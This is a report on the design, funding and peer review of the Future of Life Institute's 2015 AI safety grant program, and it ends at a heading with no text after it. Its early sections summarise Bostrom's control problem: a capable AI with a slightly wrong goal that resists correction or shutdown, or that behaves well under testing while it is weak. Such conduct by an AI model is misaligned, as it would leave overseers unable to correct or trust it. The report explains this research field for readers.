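# The 2015 Future of Life Institute AI safety grants: design, review and portfolio

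## How a conference and a $10 million gift led to a call for proposals

In January 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, pledged $10 million for research on keeping artificial intelligence safe and beneficial. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small American nonprofit, then held an international competition for such research. About 300 teams applied, and on July 1 FLI recommended 37 of them for awards totaling roughly $7 million. Most of the winners worked at universities in the United States and Britain. Their projects ranged from mathematical proofs about software to the law of autonomous weapons and the economics of automation.

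The Future of Life Institute's annual report, *Making a Difference* (2015), called this the first global research program of its kind. One argument against the program's wide range of topics is that it took attention away from the hardest question in the field, how people could keep control of an AI far more capable than themselves. A book had made that question widely known only the year before.

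### Superintelligence and the control problem

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in practically every field that matters to them. A machine that did better than the best people at physics, programming, strategy and persuasion would qualify, but a program that beats the world champion at chess does not, because it can do nothing else.

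The control problem is how to make sure that such a machine does what its makers intend. Bostrom treats it as an unusual case of what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal, such as an owner) relies on another (the agent, such as a manager) whose interests may differ. Here the principals have the advantage of building the agent themselves, but it may come to understand their safeguards better than they do.

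Two claims make the problem look hard. The first is that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable system could pursue almost any goal, including a trivial or badly worded one. The second is that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Whatever its goal, a machine will usually get further if nobody switches it off or changes that goal, and if it has plenty of resources. A machine with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction, and a superintelligent machine would be able to do so.

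Bostrom argues that testing offers limited reassurance, since a machine that understood its position could behave well while it was weak. He divides the remedies into limits on what the machine can do, such as sealing it off from the outside world or building in tripwires that shut it down, and ways of shaping its goals. He regards the limits as temporary measures and argues that a lasting solution has to lie in the machine's goals. That solution must be ready before the first superintelligence is, because there may be no second attempt.

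The argument doesn't depend on when the machine is built, so a reader can accept all of it and still think the machine is a century away. FLI's call for proposals, which survives as the *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), describes the stakes much as Bostrom does, with superhuman AI as the biggest event in human history, and possibly the last if people failed to learn how to avoid the risks.

### A volunteer institute and a meeting in Puerto Rico

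FLI was at most a year old when 2015 began. Its president was Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The tax filings on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page show revenue of $201,329 and spending of $22,410 for 2014. Musk's pledge was about fifty times that revenue. The filings show no salaries until 2021, and Tegmark wrote in the annual report that the team were "almost all volunteers working for free".

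FLI had people who could attract participants to a conference, including Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley and one of its scientific advisers. Its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", met in Puerto Rico from January 2 to 5, 2015, with 79 participants. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) reports that it brought AI researchers and industry leaders together with experts in economics, law and ethics to find promising directions for research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, paid for the whole event. Based on the shares in the annual report, FLI spent about $145,000 on conferences that year, most of it on this meeting. Tallinn had also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, which helped organize the conference. Musk, a CSER adviser, took part, as CSER (2015) noted when it announced the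 gift.

The meeting produced a research priorities document and an open letter. The document surveyed open questions in computer science, law, ethics and economics, and later served as the basis for the grant program. According to FLI's call, the letter argued that AI research had until then focused on making AI work, and had succeeded well enough to make it timely to ask how to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". It added that researchers could start on this immediately. By the end of the year, more than 8,600 people had signed the letter, many of them AI researchers.

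The letter's wording won wide support partly because signers did not have to agree on much about the far future. A specialist in software verification who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could agree that AI systems ought to do what people want, and so could an economist worried about jobs. The same wording covered the control problem, but as one concern among many, and the breadth of the later awards began there.

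### The pledge

Musk announced the $10 million on January 15, ten days after the conference ended, and gave the letter as the reason. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money.

Musk had worried about AI before 2015. In a lawsuit against the AI company OpenAI, Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, traced the worry to a 2012 conversation about the greatest threats facing society with Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. According to the complaint, Musk tried and failed to raise the money to buy DeepMind when Google moved to acquire it, and after the sale in 2014 began hosting dinners on how to counter Google and promote AI safety. This account deserves some caution, because Musk had a reason to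 show the court a charitable motive. Still, it suggests that the statement of January 2015 was incomplete. The researchers' letter probably gave Musk an occasion to act and respected allies more than it changed Musk's mind.

CSER announced that most of the money would go to technical research on AI, and the rest to related work in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. FLI published its request for proposals on January 22, a week after the pledge. Most of the dates below come from FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015).

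| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2–5, 2015 | Conference in Puerto Rico |
| January 15, 2015 | Musk announces the pledge |
| January 22, 2015 | FLI publishes the request for proposals |
| March 1, 2015 | Deadline for initial proposals |
| About March 21, 2015 | FLI invites selected applicants to write full proposals |
| May 17, 2015 | Deadline for full proposals |
| July 1, 2015 | FLI announces its recommendations; checks on the recipients begin |
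| September 1, 2015 | First payments; the grant period starts |
| August 31, 2016 | One-year grants end |
| August 31, 2018 | Multi-year grants end |

The competition was the first wave of the program. FLI planned to award about $6 million of the $10 million in 2015 and expected later competitions to focus on the most successful areas. It ended up recommending more than it had planned, with about $1.2 million coming from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

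### How the money reached the researchers

FLI distributed Musk's money through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large Californian charity. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account held by a sponsoring charity, which makes grants from it on someone else's advice. The donor gets tax relief when paying money in, and the law sets no deadline for paying it out.

According to its call for proposals, FLI collected the applications, had experts review them and advised the fund on which grants to make. The fund then made the grants. Afterward, FLI followed the research through reports from the grantees, while the fund dealt mainly with the grants offices of their institutions. FLI's lists describe awards as "recommended for funding" because its role in awarding the grants was formally advisory.

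According to the Future of Life Institute's FAQ for applicants, *An International Request for Proposals*, each award went to the researcher's institution, which passed it on and could keep at most 15% for its general costs. People without an institution could enter the first stage but needed a host by the second. FLI offered to suggest organizations that would administer a grant for them.

A three-year award did not guarantee three years of money, because a committee would read each team's annual progress report and decide whether to renew the grant. FLI warned applicants in its FAQ that the committee would probably drop some projects, cut funding for others, and offer a few of them more than they had asked for. The sums FLI announced in July 2015 were therefore planned amounts. According to its annual report, FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, 89% of it on the research grants. That is about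 $2.6 million, mostly in first installments, or a little over a third of the $7.1 million awarded.

### A procedure borrowed from physics

FLI had no paid staff, but it opened an international grants competition one week after its funding was publicly announced. It could probably do this because two of its leaders had done the same thing before. Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist on FLI's board, had earlier founded the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which funds the kind of speculative research in physics and cosmology that government agencies tend to pass over.

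The resemblance goes beyond the two founders. FQXi's *Zenith Grants*, the page for its main grant program, describes awards made either directly or through a donor-advised fund, and that fund too is at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Proposals go through expert peer review "similar to that employed by national scientific funding agencies". FLI's call described its review in nearly the same words, except that the model was "all major U.S. scientific funding agencies". FQXi opens its program to researchers and "outreach specialists", an unusual pairing that also appears in FLI's FAQ. Some hosts also recur, including Theiss Research, a nonprofit that administers grants for scientists outside universities, which is listed as the host for FQXi awards in 2008 and 2013 and for two of FLI's 37.

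The FQXi page is recent enough to list awards from 2020, so the shared phrases alone don't show which organization used them first. But FQXi had made awards in four rounds (2006, 2008, 2010 and 2013) before FLI published its call, and the same two people designed both programs, so they very likely had the first in mind when they designed the second.

No award in those four FQXi rounds exceeded $170,000, and many were well under $100,000. FLI planned larger project grants, of about $100,000 to $500,000 for small teams, and center grants of up to $1.5 million to found a research center on AI policy. The FQXi rounds offered no model for the center grants. FQXi's applicants work in physics, an old discipline with plenty of qualified reviewers, but in January 2015 hardly anyone had made a career of AI safety. FLI told applicants in its call that they needed no earlier publications on the subject.

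### How much of the $10 million Musk paid

The sources agree that Musk funded the program, but they do not establish how much of the pledge he had paid by any given date. The first announcements differ on whether the money had changed hands. CSER wrote on January 15 that Musk "has provided" it. A week later, FLI's own notice, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015), said that he "has decided to donate" and referred to a pledge. By February 1, the newsletter was reporting that he "has donated" the full sum. These may be three careless wordings of the same fact, but none gives a date of payment. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page states that Musk funded the first academic grant program in AI safety, but it gives neither the amount nor a payment date.

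The tax filing figures that ProPublica publishes do not show how much of the pledge Musk paid. FLI's revenue from 2015 to 2018 totaled about $10.4 million, close to the pledge, but that total includes gifts from every donor, and the published figures do not separate them. Money that Musk paid directly into the fund in Silicon Valley would normally appear in the community foundation's accounts, not in FLI's revenue.

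FLI's 2015 tax filing shows expenses of $1.7 million, while its annual report shows $2.9 million, and neither document explains the difference. If the fund had paid all the grants directly, FLI's own expenses should have been closer to $0.3 million, and if all the grants had gone through FLI's books, the two totals should match. Perhaps the fund paid some grants directly and the rest went through FLI.

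Musk's private foundation is unlikely to have made an early payment. Coren (2020) reviewed its tax filings for Quartz in *All the causes Elon Musk's foundation has donated money to since 2002* and found that it gave away an average of $493,801 a year from 2002 to 2015, or less than $7 million in total. By 2015 it had $57,000 left. It became rich only in 2016, when Musk gave it 1.2 million Tesla shares, and much of what it then paid out went into donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, where outsiders can no longer trace it. The foundation did later send FLI $4 million, apparently in 2021, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022). If that date is right, the payment came some three years too late to fund any of the 2015 awards. Musk may have given the money personally in January 2015.

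The original complaint in Musk's suit against OpenAI leaves the gift to FLI out of its account of 2012 to 2015, although Musk's record as a donor to AI safety is part of the suit's background. The account goes from the dinners and a meeting with President Obama straight to Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive. The corresponding pages of *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) also omit the gift, but they add that Musk agreed in June 2015 to finance the laboratory that became OpenAI. FLI named its winners shortly afterward, on July 1.

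Musk's contribution to the 2015 round can still be roughly estimated. FLI's annual report names two donors to the grant program, Musk and Open Philanthropy. If nobody else funded the awards and every team received its full amount, subtracting Open Philanthropy's $1.2 million from the $7.1 million leaves about $5.9 million from Musk, close to the $6 million FLI had planned to spend. Both conditions are uncertain, especially the second, because FLI had told applicants to expect some grants to end early.

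## What the call asked for: robust and beneficial AI, and impact per dollar

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) set two criteria in its call for proposals. A project had to be "topical", meaning relevant to keeping AI robust and beneficial, and "impactful", meaning expected to have a large positive effect per dollar spent. FLI applied both criteria to the short initial proposals and again to the full proposals it invited.

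### Robust and beneficial, but not merely more capable

Research met the first criterion if it focused on making AI "more robust and/or beneficial", as opposed to "the standard goal of making AI more capable". *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), the document from the Puerto Rico meeting, explains both terms. Beneficial AI is good for society, and robust AI delivers its benefits dependably because it does what people want. Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the Oxford researcher Daniel Dewey drafted the document, and they considered this focus a real change for a field that had so far concentrated on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". A better image classifier, for example, can be used to sort medical scans or to guide missiles.

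Because FLI wrote "and/or", a project could aim to make AI either robust or beneficial. A proof that an autopilot never stalls the plane makes AI more robust, whatever the plane is for. A study of taxes in an automated economy might make AI more beneficial without changing how any machine behaves. FLI told applicants that any project with either aim was eligible, even if its topic was on none of the lists.

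Robustness and capability overlap, because reliability is part of what makes a machine capable. A car that recognizes pedestrians in heavy rain is both safer and a better product. FLI judged projects by their explicit focus and ignored their side effects. That was probably the only workable rule, but it gave a lot of weight to how applicants described their own work.

Among eligible projects, FLI gave priority to research that would help keep AI robust and beneficial even if it became far more capable. Projects could qualify by directly studying advanced future AI, which a reviewer can easily check, or by addressing a near-term problem whose solution was likely to be an important first step toward solving a long-term one. The second claim depends on a guess about which of today's techniques will still matter for future AI, and almost anyone working on dependable software could make some case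 for it. FLI never stated how much the priority counted, so a strong near-term proposal could beat a weak one about superintelligence.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark justified spending on long-term safety by analogy with home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down. They claimed only that few researchers would confidently say AI had a negligible chance of soon surpassing people at most cognitive tasks, given how badly experts had done at such predictions. In 1933, for example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The analogy supports a modest investment in long-term safety but doesn't establish how much of a $6 million program should go there.

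### Verification, validity, security and control

FLI grouped its computer science topics under four headings from the priorities document, each corresponding to a different way a system can go wrong.

Verification means proving that a system meets a written specification. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. AI is harder to verify than ordinary software, because a robot works in surroundings that its designers only partly know, and a learning system keeps changing after they finish it.

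A proof of this kind has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ". Even when the proof is correct, the machine can behave badly, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. Validity is the problem of avoiding such outcomes. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will meet this requirement by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Its makers should have required a clean floor. No proof would have caught the mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" against which to check ψ.

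Security deals with deliberate manipulation by outsiders. For example, if a spam filter learns from its users' reports, an attacker could flood it with false reports until it lets the attacker's messages through.

Finally, control is about what people can do when a running system turns out to be wrong. For example, when a self-driving car meets a situation it can't handle, it has to return control to a driver who may have been reading. The car must notice the difficulty early, get the driver's attention and stay safe until the driver takes over.

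Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the published version of the document, give each heading a long-term counterpart:

- **Verification:** An AI that rewrites itself would need to prove that its successor is safe. Gödel's incompleteness theorem gets in the way, because a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly establish that a similar system is sound.
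- **Validity:** Nobody can write down everything people care about, so a machine might have to infer it from their behavior, an approach known as value learning.
- **Security:** If a system's goals are doubtful, its makers may need a "container" that limits what it can reach.
- **Control:** The aim is a "corrigible" system, one that doesn't resist being shut down or altered.

The heading "control" is therefore narrower than Bostrom's control problem. His preferred remedy, shaping the machine's goals, belongs mostly under validity, and sealing the machine off belongs under security. A count of the projects filed under control would therefore miss much of the work on his problem.

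### Law, economics, education and policy

Most of the questions FLI listed under law and ethics were about machines already in use or close to it. FLI asked who should be liable when an autonomous system does harm, whether governments should ban some kinds of autonomous weapon, and how far privacy can survive as AI gets better at interpreting camera footage and email. Under machine ethics, which tries to build moral judgment into a machine's decisions, it asked how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain and expensive damage to property. The priorities document explains why liability also matters for safety. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 road deaths in the United States each year, their makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits for the remaining deaths and no thanks for the lives saved.

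In economics, FLI asked which jobs machines would take over and when, what labor policy could do about it, and how a society with little employment could flourish. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark suggested studying groups that have lived comfortably without having to work, from the aristocrats of antiquity to many citizens of present-day Qatar. Unemployment is strongly linked to unhappiness and isolation, and they hoped these cases would show which customs and policies can break that link.

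The priorities document has no section on education and outreach. FLI added them in the call, proposing summer and winter schools for young AI researchers and short courses for journalists, policymakers and philanthropists. The call also gave more weight to policy, which takes up two questions in the document's section on law and ethics but was the subject of the center grants, the largest awards on offer. A center was to identify possible AI policies, choose criteria for judging them (such as whether they could be enforced or would stifle useful technology) and then determine which policies best met those criteria. FLI expected most of the effort to go into the last task, which required detailed forecasts of how AI would develop under each policy.

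FLI also published a rough breakdown of how it expected to divide the money. The dollar figures below are calculated from its percentages and the $6 million it planned to award.

| Area | Expected share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | $3.0 million |
| Policy | 20% | $1.2 million |
| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | $0.9 million |
| Education | 15% | $0.9 million |

These shares were not binding. FLI wrote that the division would depend on the number and quality of the applications, and the awards did differ from the planned shares. Education and conferences, for example, received only about half of the sum in the table. At the planned grant sizes, $3.0 million would pay for 6 to 30 computer science projects. The policy share would cover two small centers but was less than the $1.5 million maximum for one center, so FLI could fund a center of that size only by taking money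 from another area.

### Eight factors and no weights

For the second test, reviewers were to rate each proposal by its expected positive impact per dollar, "taking all relevant factors into account". FLI named eight:

1. intellectual merit, rigor and originality
2. the chance of success multiplied by the importance of success
3. the likelihood of opening up fruitful new lines of research
4. feasibility in the time available
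5. the team's qualifications for the topic
6. the part the grant might play in someone's career
7. cost-effectiveness, with tight budgets encouraged
8. the potential to reach other researchers and the public through outreach

The list closely resembles that of Tegmark and Aguirre's earlier physics funder, FQXi. FQXi's *FAQs* lists seven factors in the same order and nearly the same words as FLI's first seven, and omits only outreach. But FQXi seeks to maximize "scientific impact per dollar", while FLI sought to maximize "positive impact", which is much broader. Even so, most of FLI's factors describe good science, and none mentions making AI safer. A reviewer who cared chiefly about safety had to count it under the second factor, as part of how important a project's success would be.

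The American science agencies don't divide by cost in this way. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a large federal funder of university research, judges all proposals on intellectual merit and broader impacts, according to NSF's *Merit Review*. NSF's *Merit Review Process* (2015), a set of slides from November of that year, states that the agency would not review a proposal whose summary lacked a separate statement on each criterion. An excellent but expensive project can do well on both, whereas under FLI's test doubling the budget halves the score unless the extra money buys extra results.

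The Future of Life Institute (FLI) set no upper limit on requests, but its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) warned that an inappropriately high budget for a proposal might end up "effectively pricing it out of the market", and that referees could suggest cuts. FLI would pay for salaries, relief from teaching, modest travel and workshops, but not for costly equipment or computing facilities. It capped overhead, the host institution's general costs, at 15%. This was well below the rate American research universities usually charge on federal grants, and some applicants complained. The cap makes sense if the aim is research per dollar, since money spent on buildings and administration buys no extra research for the funder, but it leaves the institution to cover any remaining overhead from other sources.

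Several of the eight factors conflict. A proposal with a small chance of a very important result can score well on the second and badly on the fourth. A famous professor has stronger qualifications, but a grant does more for a newcomer's career, and in a field this young the newcomer may have no track record. FLI also asked for originality along with plausibility and scientific value. Heinze (2008), in *Funding schemes for ground-breaking research*, noted that judging proposals on plausibility and scientific value encourages conformity with current practice, while valuing originality does the opposite. FLI advised applicants to state what they would produce in each year of the grant, which is harder for someone who doesn't yet know whether the problem has a solution than for someone building a software tool.

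### A safe proposal and a risky one

An invented example shows how much depended on the reviewer. Suppose Proposal A costs $100,000 and has a 90% chance of producing a useful testing tool, worth 10 units of benefit on some agreed scale. Proposal B costs $500,000 and has a 5% chance of solving a basic problem in the control of advanced AI, worth 1,000 units.

The expected benefit is the chance of success times the value of success. For A this is 0.9 × 10 = 9 units, and for B it is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units. Dividing by cost gives 9 units per $100,000 for A and 10 for B, so B ranks slightly higher. If the reviewer puts B's chance of success at 4% instead of 5%, B falls to 8 and A ranks higher. The formula makes the reviewer's assumptions visible, but the reviewer still has to supply them, and no one can tell a 4% chance from a 5% chance in a project of this kind. The figure of 1,000 units is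 even less certain.

A reviewer who scored the eight factors separately and added the points would probably choose A by a wide margin. B would lose points for its low chance of success under the second factor, again for feasibility under the fourth, and for its price under the seventh, although the calculation above already includes all of this. FLI said it could support high-risk research if the payoff was high enough. A checklist tends to work against that intention unless reviewers keep the overall ratio in mind.

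The choice also looks different for a whole program. With $6 million, FLI could fund sixty projects like A, for an expected 540 units and a nearly certain respectable result, or twelve like B, for an expected 600. If the twelve succeed or fail independently, there is about a 54% chance (0.95^12) that all of them fail. A funder that cares only about the expected total should choose the twelve. One that hopes to show donors some results after three years might reasonably prefer the sixty, or a mixture.

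### Research that nobody else would pay for

FLI also wanted its money to "complement, not supplement, conventional funding". It aimed to support work that would otherwise not happen because it was long-term, speculative, non-commercial or out of the mainstream. It therefore told applicants that a rigorous proposal suited to FLI would generally be a poor candidate for the NSF, DARPA (the US military's research agency) or a company's research budget, and vice versa, though it expected some overlap.

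This reasoning depends on what economists and funders call additionality, the difference that money makes compared with what would have happened without it. In the invented example, suppose there was an 80% chance that the NSF would have funded Proposal A anyway, and a 10% chance that it would have funded Proposal B. FLI's grant then changes the outcome for A only one time in five, so its expected benefit per $100,000 falls from 9 units to 1.8, while B's falls only from 10 to 9. B's expected benefit is now five times A's, though the two were almost equal before. This overstates the gap somewhat, because if FLI pays for A, the NSF can spend its money on something else of value. Still, knowing who else would fund a project can matter more than having a better estimate of its chance of success.

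FLI was also following FQXi here. Tegmark had announced the same preference in Physics Today's *Foundational Questions Institute* (2005). The following year, Aguirre wrote in a guest post on the physics blog Cosmic Variance that FQXi's aim was to fund rigorous research that would "otherwise go unperformed".

Readers of that post raised problems with choosing unconventional research. One asked about Kenneth Wilson, whose long and risky calculations had changed how physicists think about systems at different scales. Aguirre answered that FQXi would have been pleased to fund Wilson but might have had trouble recognizing beforehand that his work was more than a technical advance. He called this "the real challenge" in choosing projects. Another objected that some of FQXi's examples of unconventional topics, such as the arrow of time, were mainstream. Aguirre conceded that they might be, but said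 they had been unconventional only a few years before. If a topic becomes respectable that fast, a funder can easily end up paying for research that the agencies have just started to support.

Using the NSF's likely refusal as a recommendation is also difficult because agencies turn down far more proposals for being weak than for being unconventional. FLI's rule applied only to rigorous proposals, so reviewers had to judge quality before considering whether other funders were likely to support them.

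### Recast research and the 500-word summary

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) expected some applicants to describe their usual work in the language of the call. Its FAQ included a question from an imaginary researcher who wanted to "repackage" a fairly mainstream AI program. FLI called this "fishing for money" and replied that it would not fund such proposals, or renew any it had funded by mistake.

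The refusal makes more sense as a rule about additionality than about relevance. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's document often referred to established fields such as formal verification, computer security and control theory. A researcher in one of these fields might honestly find that their existing work already fitted the call. Having started earlier would not make that work less useful, but another grant would add little if somebody was already paying for it.

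At the first stage, reviewers had little information to separate such cases. Applicants for a project grant sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, a budget description of up to 200 words and a CV with a full list of publications. FLI required the summary to explain why the project was topical and impactful, so every applicant, sincere or not, had to write about safety. Some already knew the vocabulary. Thomas Dietterich, David Parkes, Heather Roff, Francesca Rossi and Bart Selman had all commented on the priorities document, and all five later won awards, as did Russell, its first-named author. In so small a field, the people who understood the questions best were likely both to be consulted and to apply, so this isn't evidence of favoritism. It does mean that fluency in the language of the call was a poor guide to whether the research was new.

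The publication list was more informative. A reviewer who knew the area might well notice if the summary read like the applicant's last five papers with a new opening sentence. But this test would make an honest specialist look suspicious too, and FLI wanted teams qualified for their topic. A better sign is whether the project would produce something that the older work had no reason to produce. For example, someone who has spent years raising a classifier's accuracy would be doing different research if they measured how often it is confidently wrong. If they proposed to raise the accuracy further, on the grounds that accurate systems are safer, they would only be describing the same research differently.

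Applicants did not have to list their current and pending grants, or explain how the project fitted into their present research, until the full proposal. Reviewers at the first screening could therefore judge a project's relevance fairly well, but they could hardly judge whether the work would have happened without the grant, beyond what they happened to know about the applicant. FLI had another chance to catch mistakes at the annual renewals. Critics still worried later that some grantees had relabeled existing work.

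### Three awards near the boundary

Three of the funded projects show how the tests worked in hard cases. The Future of Life Institute's announcement of the winners, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, summarizes all three.

Fuxin Li of Oregon State University studied deep neural networks that recognize objects in images. By 2015 these networks worked very well, but researchers did not understand why, and changes to an image too small for people to see could make them fail. Li proposed to investigate why training succeeds, so that it would need less manual adjustment, and to estimate how far to trust each answer. Natural images fill only a small, structured part of the space of possible pixel patterns. Li planned to measure how far a new image lay from the region that the network had learned to handle, and to treat a large distance as a warning. A robot could then avoid a dangerous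 maneuver when its vision was unreliable.

The second half of this project, on knowing when a system will fail, fits the call well. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, the longer list to which FLI directed applicants, includes a question about the risks that instability in deep learning could create for AI agents. The first half is harder to defend. Training that needs less human effort makes deep learning cheaper and easier to use, which was the standard goal of the whole field. Even FLI's *Making Deep Learning More Robust* (2017) placed Li's research among "the basic machine learning aspects of deep learning", though it mentioned robustness in the same sentence.

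Li's award also fits poorly with the rule about conventional funders. The grant database Grantome lists an NSF award for research on how deep networks learn and what limits them, with a budget starting on September 1, 2015, the same day as FLI's grant period. Another NSF project on Grantome, apparently from the following year, aimed to explain why deep learning succeeds and to derive performance guarantees, which is close to Li's own question. Neither shows that the NSF would have funded Li, and in 2015 projects on predicting a network's failures were less common than projects on its successes. The award was at least small. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Fuxin Li*, puts it at $121,642, near the bottom of the planned range, and gives the project's title as "Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong", which describes the half of the project that belonged in the program.

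Long Ouyang's project was about program synthesis, in which a person describes what a program should do, often by giving a few examples of inputs and outputs, and the computer writes candidate programs to match. Existing systems took such descriptions literally. A system asked for a word that starts with the letter a might return just "a", which is correct but useless. Ouyang wanted to borrow from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how listeners work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Suppose a user gives "apple" and "anchor" as examples. Both "any word" and "words beginning with a" fit. But someone who wanted any word would be unlikely to pick two that begin with a, so a listener who considers why the user chose these examples will prefer the second reading.

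This is the robot vacuum's problem on a small scale, where a system satisfies the request as stated but misses what the person wanted. Ouyang also presented the project as work on validity, so the case for its relevance is stronger than the phrase "program synthesis" suggests. The case is weaker on the requirement to avoid mere capability, because guessing users' intentions makes a synthesizer better, and companies had good reason to build one that could. Microsoft had put a simple form of synthesis from examples into Excel in 2013. Companies were less likely to pay for the link with pragmatics as a general account of how machines might interpret instructions, and the award looks like a good use of FLI's money if the project delivered that.

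Bart Selman's project raises the opposite difficulty, because it had an obvious connection with superintelligence but no direct effect on how any AI system behaves. Selman proposed to use computational complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, to predict whether AI could scale up to superhuman intelligence and how fast. For example, if planning one more step ahead always doubled the work, a computer a thousand times faster could plan only about ten steps further, since 2 to the tenth power is 1,024. If the most important problems are like this, a machine that improved its own hardware would gain less than the size of the improvement suggests. But many of the theory's results about hard problems rest on unproved assumptions or describe only the worst case, and an AI might do very well on the cases that come up in practice.

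FLI's definition opened with research that "aims to help maximize the societal benefit of AI", and knowing how much warning people will have is useful for that, even though a forecast doesn't, strictly speaking, make AI more robust or beneficial. The survey has a chapter on forecasting, and one of its questions, about how much a machine could improve itself with given amounts of computation, is very close to Selman's. The project also fit the priority for advanced AI well, and it was speculative enough that a conventional agency might well have declined it.

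Its premise was its weak point. Selman begins his summary by claiming that AI researchers generally agree human-level AI will arrive within one or two decades, though the technical abstract narrows this to "a range of cognitive tasks". But Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote, in the document Selman had commented on, that researchers' estimates of the chance of success in the foreseeable future "vary widely".

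## How expert peer review cut about 300 proposals to 37

FLI chose its winners in two stages. In March 2015 reviewers screened short summaries from about 300 applicants, and FLI invited roughly 75 of them to write full proposals. Outside experts assessed the full proposals after the May deadline. In late June a panel ranked them, picked 37 for awards and set the budgets.

### From 300 summaries to 75 full proposals

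FLI allowed about three weeks for the screening. According to its FAQ, the outside reviewers at this stage were experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors, with a few from industry. Applicants could submit several ideas, but FLI would invite at most one full proposal from each lead researcher or closely connected group.

Tegmark (2015) wrote in *AI grant results*, a March 30 post, that FLI had invited "roughly the strongest quarter of the applicants", which comes to about 75. The call, the FAQ and the annual report don't give the number of invitations.

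| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Initial proposals | about 300 | |
| Invitations to write a full proposal | about 75 | 25% |
| Awards | 37 | 49% |

Some teams withdrew after being invited, so the panel probably funded slightly more than half of the proposals it considered. Most of the rejections came in March.

Screening applicants before asking for full proposals saved a great deal of work. At 15 pages each, 300 full proposals would have come to 4,500 pages, compared with about 1,100 for 75, and some 225 teams never had to write one. But FLI made its largest cut, from about 300 to 75, when it had the least evidence about each project.

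The short form also attracted people who might not have attempted a full proposal. Kaj Sotala, commenting on the LessWrong post *Request for proposals for Musk/FLI grants*, which reproduced FLI's email about the competition, had at least three possible topics but doubted being able to do rigorous technical work. Sotala considered applying anyway because the first stage "doesn't commit me to anything yet". Sotala's proposal, on teaching AI systems humanlike concepts, reached the second round and received $20,000, the smallest of the 37 awards.

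### The full proposals and the June panel

Applicants who reached the second stage sent a research plan, a detailed budget and the names of three recommended referees. The Future of Life Institute promised in its call that outside experts would review the plans confidentially. A panel of scientists would then make the final ranking and adjust budgets where necessary.

The panel met in late June, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains why Open Philanthropy added its own money to the program. (GiveWell, a charity evaluator, co-founded Open Philanthropy.) FLI therefore had about six weeks after the May 17 deadline to get expert opinions on subjects as different as formal verification and the law of weapons, and to reach a decision. Open Philanthropy staff attended the meeting, and one of them, Howie Lempel, also helped draw up the final budgets. Open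 Philanthropy later estimated that about ten projects would have lost some of their value without this help.

About 12% of applicants succeeded, a lower rate than at the big American funding agencies of the time. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) puts the rate at one in four for the National Science Foundation and under one in six for the National Institutes of Health. A 500-word entry took much less effort than a federal application and probably drew more long shots, which would explain a little of the gap.

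The success rate was only about half as high when measured by money rather than by number of proposals. According to the Future of Life Institute's annual report, applicants requested $105 million in total, an average of $350,000 each. The awards listed in the report add up to $6.7 million, slightly less than its headline figure of $7.1 million, so FLI granted between 6% and 7% of the amount requested. The gap between the two rates means that the typical winner either had asked for less than the average applicant or had accepted a cut.

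### Sixteen reviewers

The annual report lists 16 grant reviewers but does not specify which stage they worked on. If they did the March screening, reading each initial proposal once would have meant about 19 proposals per person, and reading each three times about 56. Reading 56 summaries of 500 words, or 28,000 words in total, plus the CVs would take a few days. If they reviewed the second stage, reading each of the 75 full proposals three times would have meant about 14 per person, or some 210 pages.

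Neither load is unusual. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* describes biomedical panels run by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which had a similar success rate of 11% and reviewed an average of 25 applications in two days. However, these panels had more reviewers per application, with a median of ten. To match that in the March screening, each of FLI's 16 reviewers would have had to read nearly 190 summaries.

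FLI's review was also cheap. The annual report's spending breakdown lists grant peer review separately, and it can have cost no more than $58,000, or 2% of the $2.9 million spent in 2015.

### What three readings can establish

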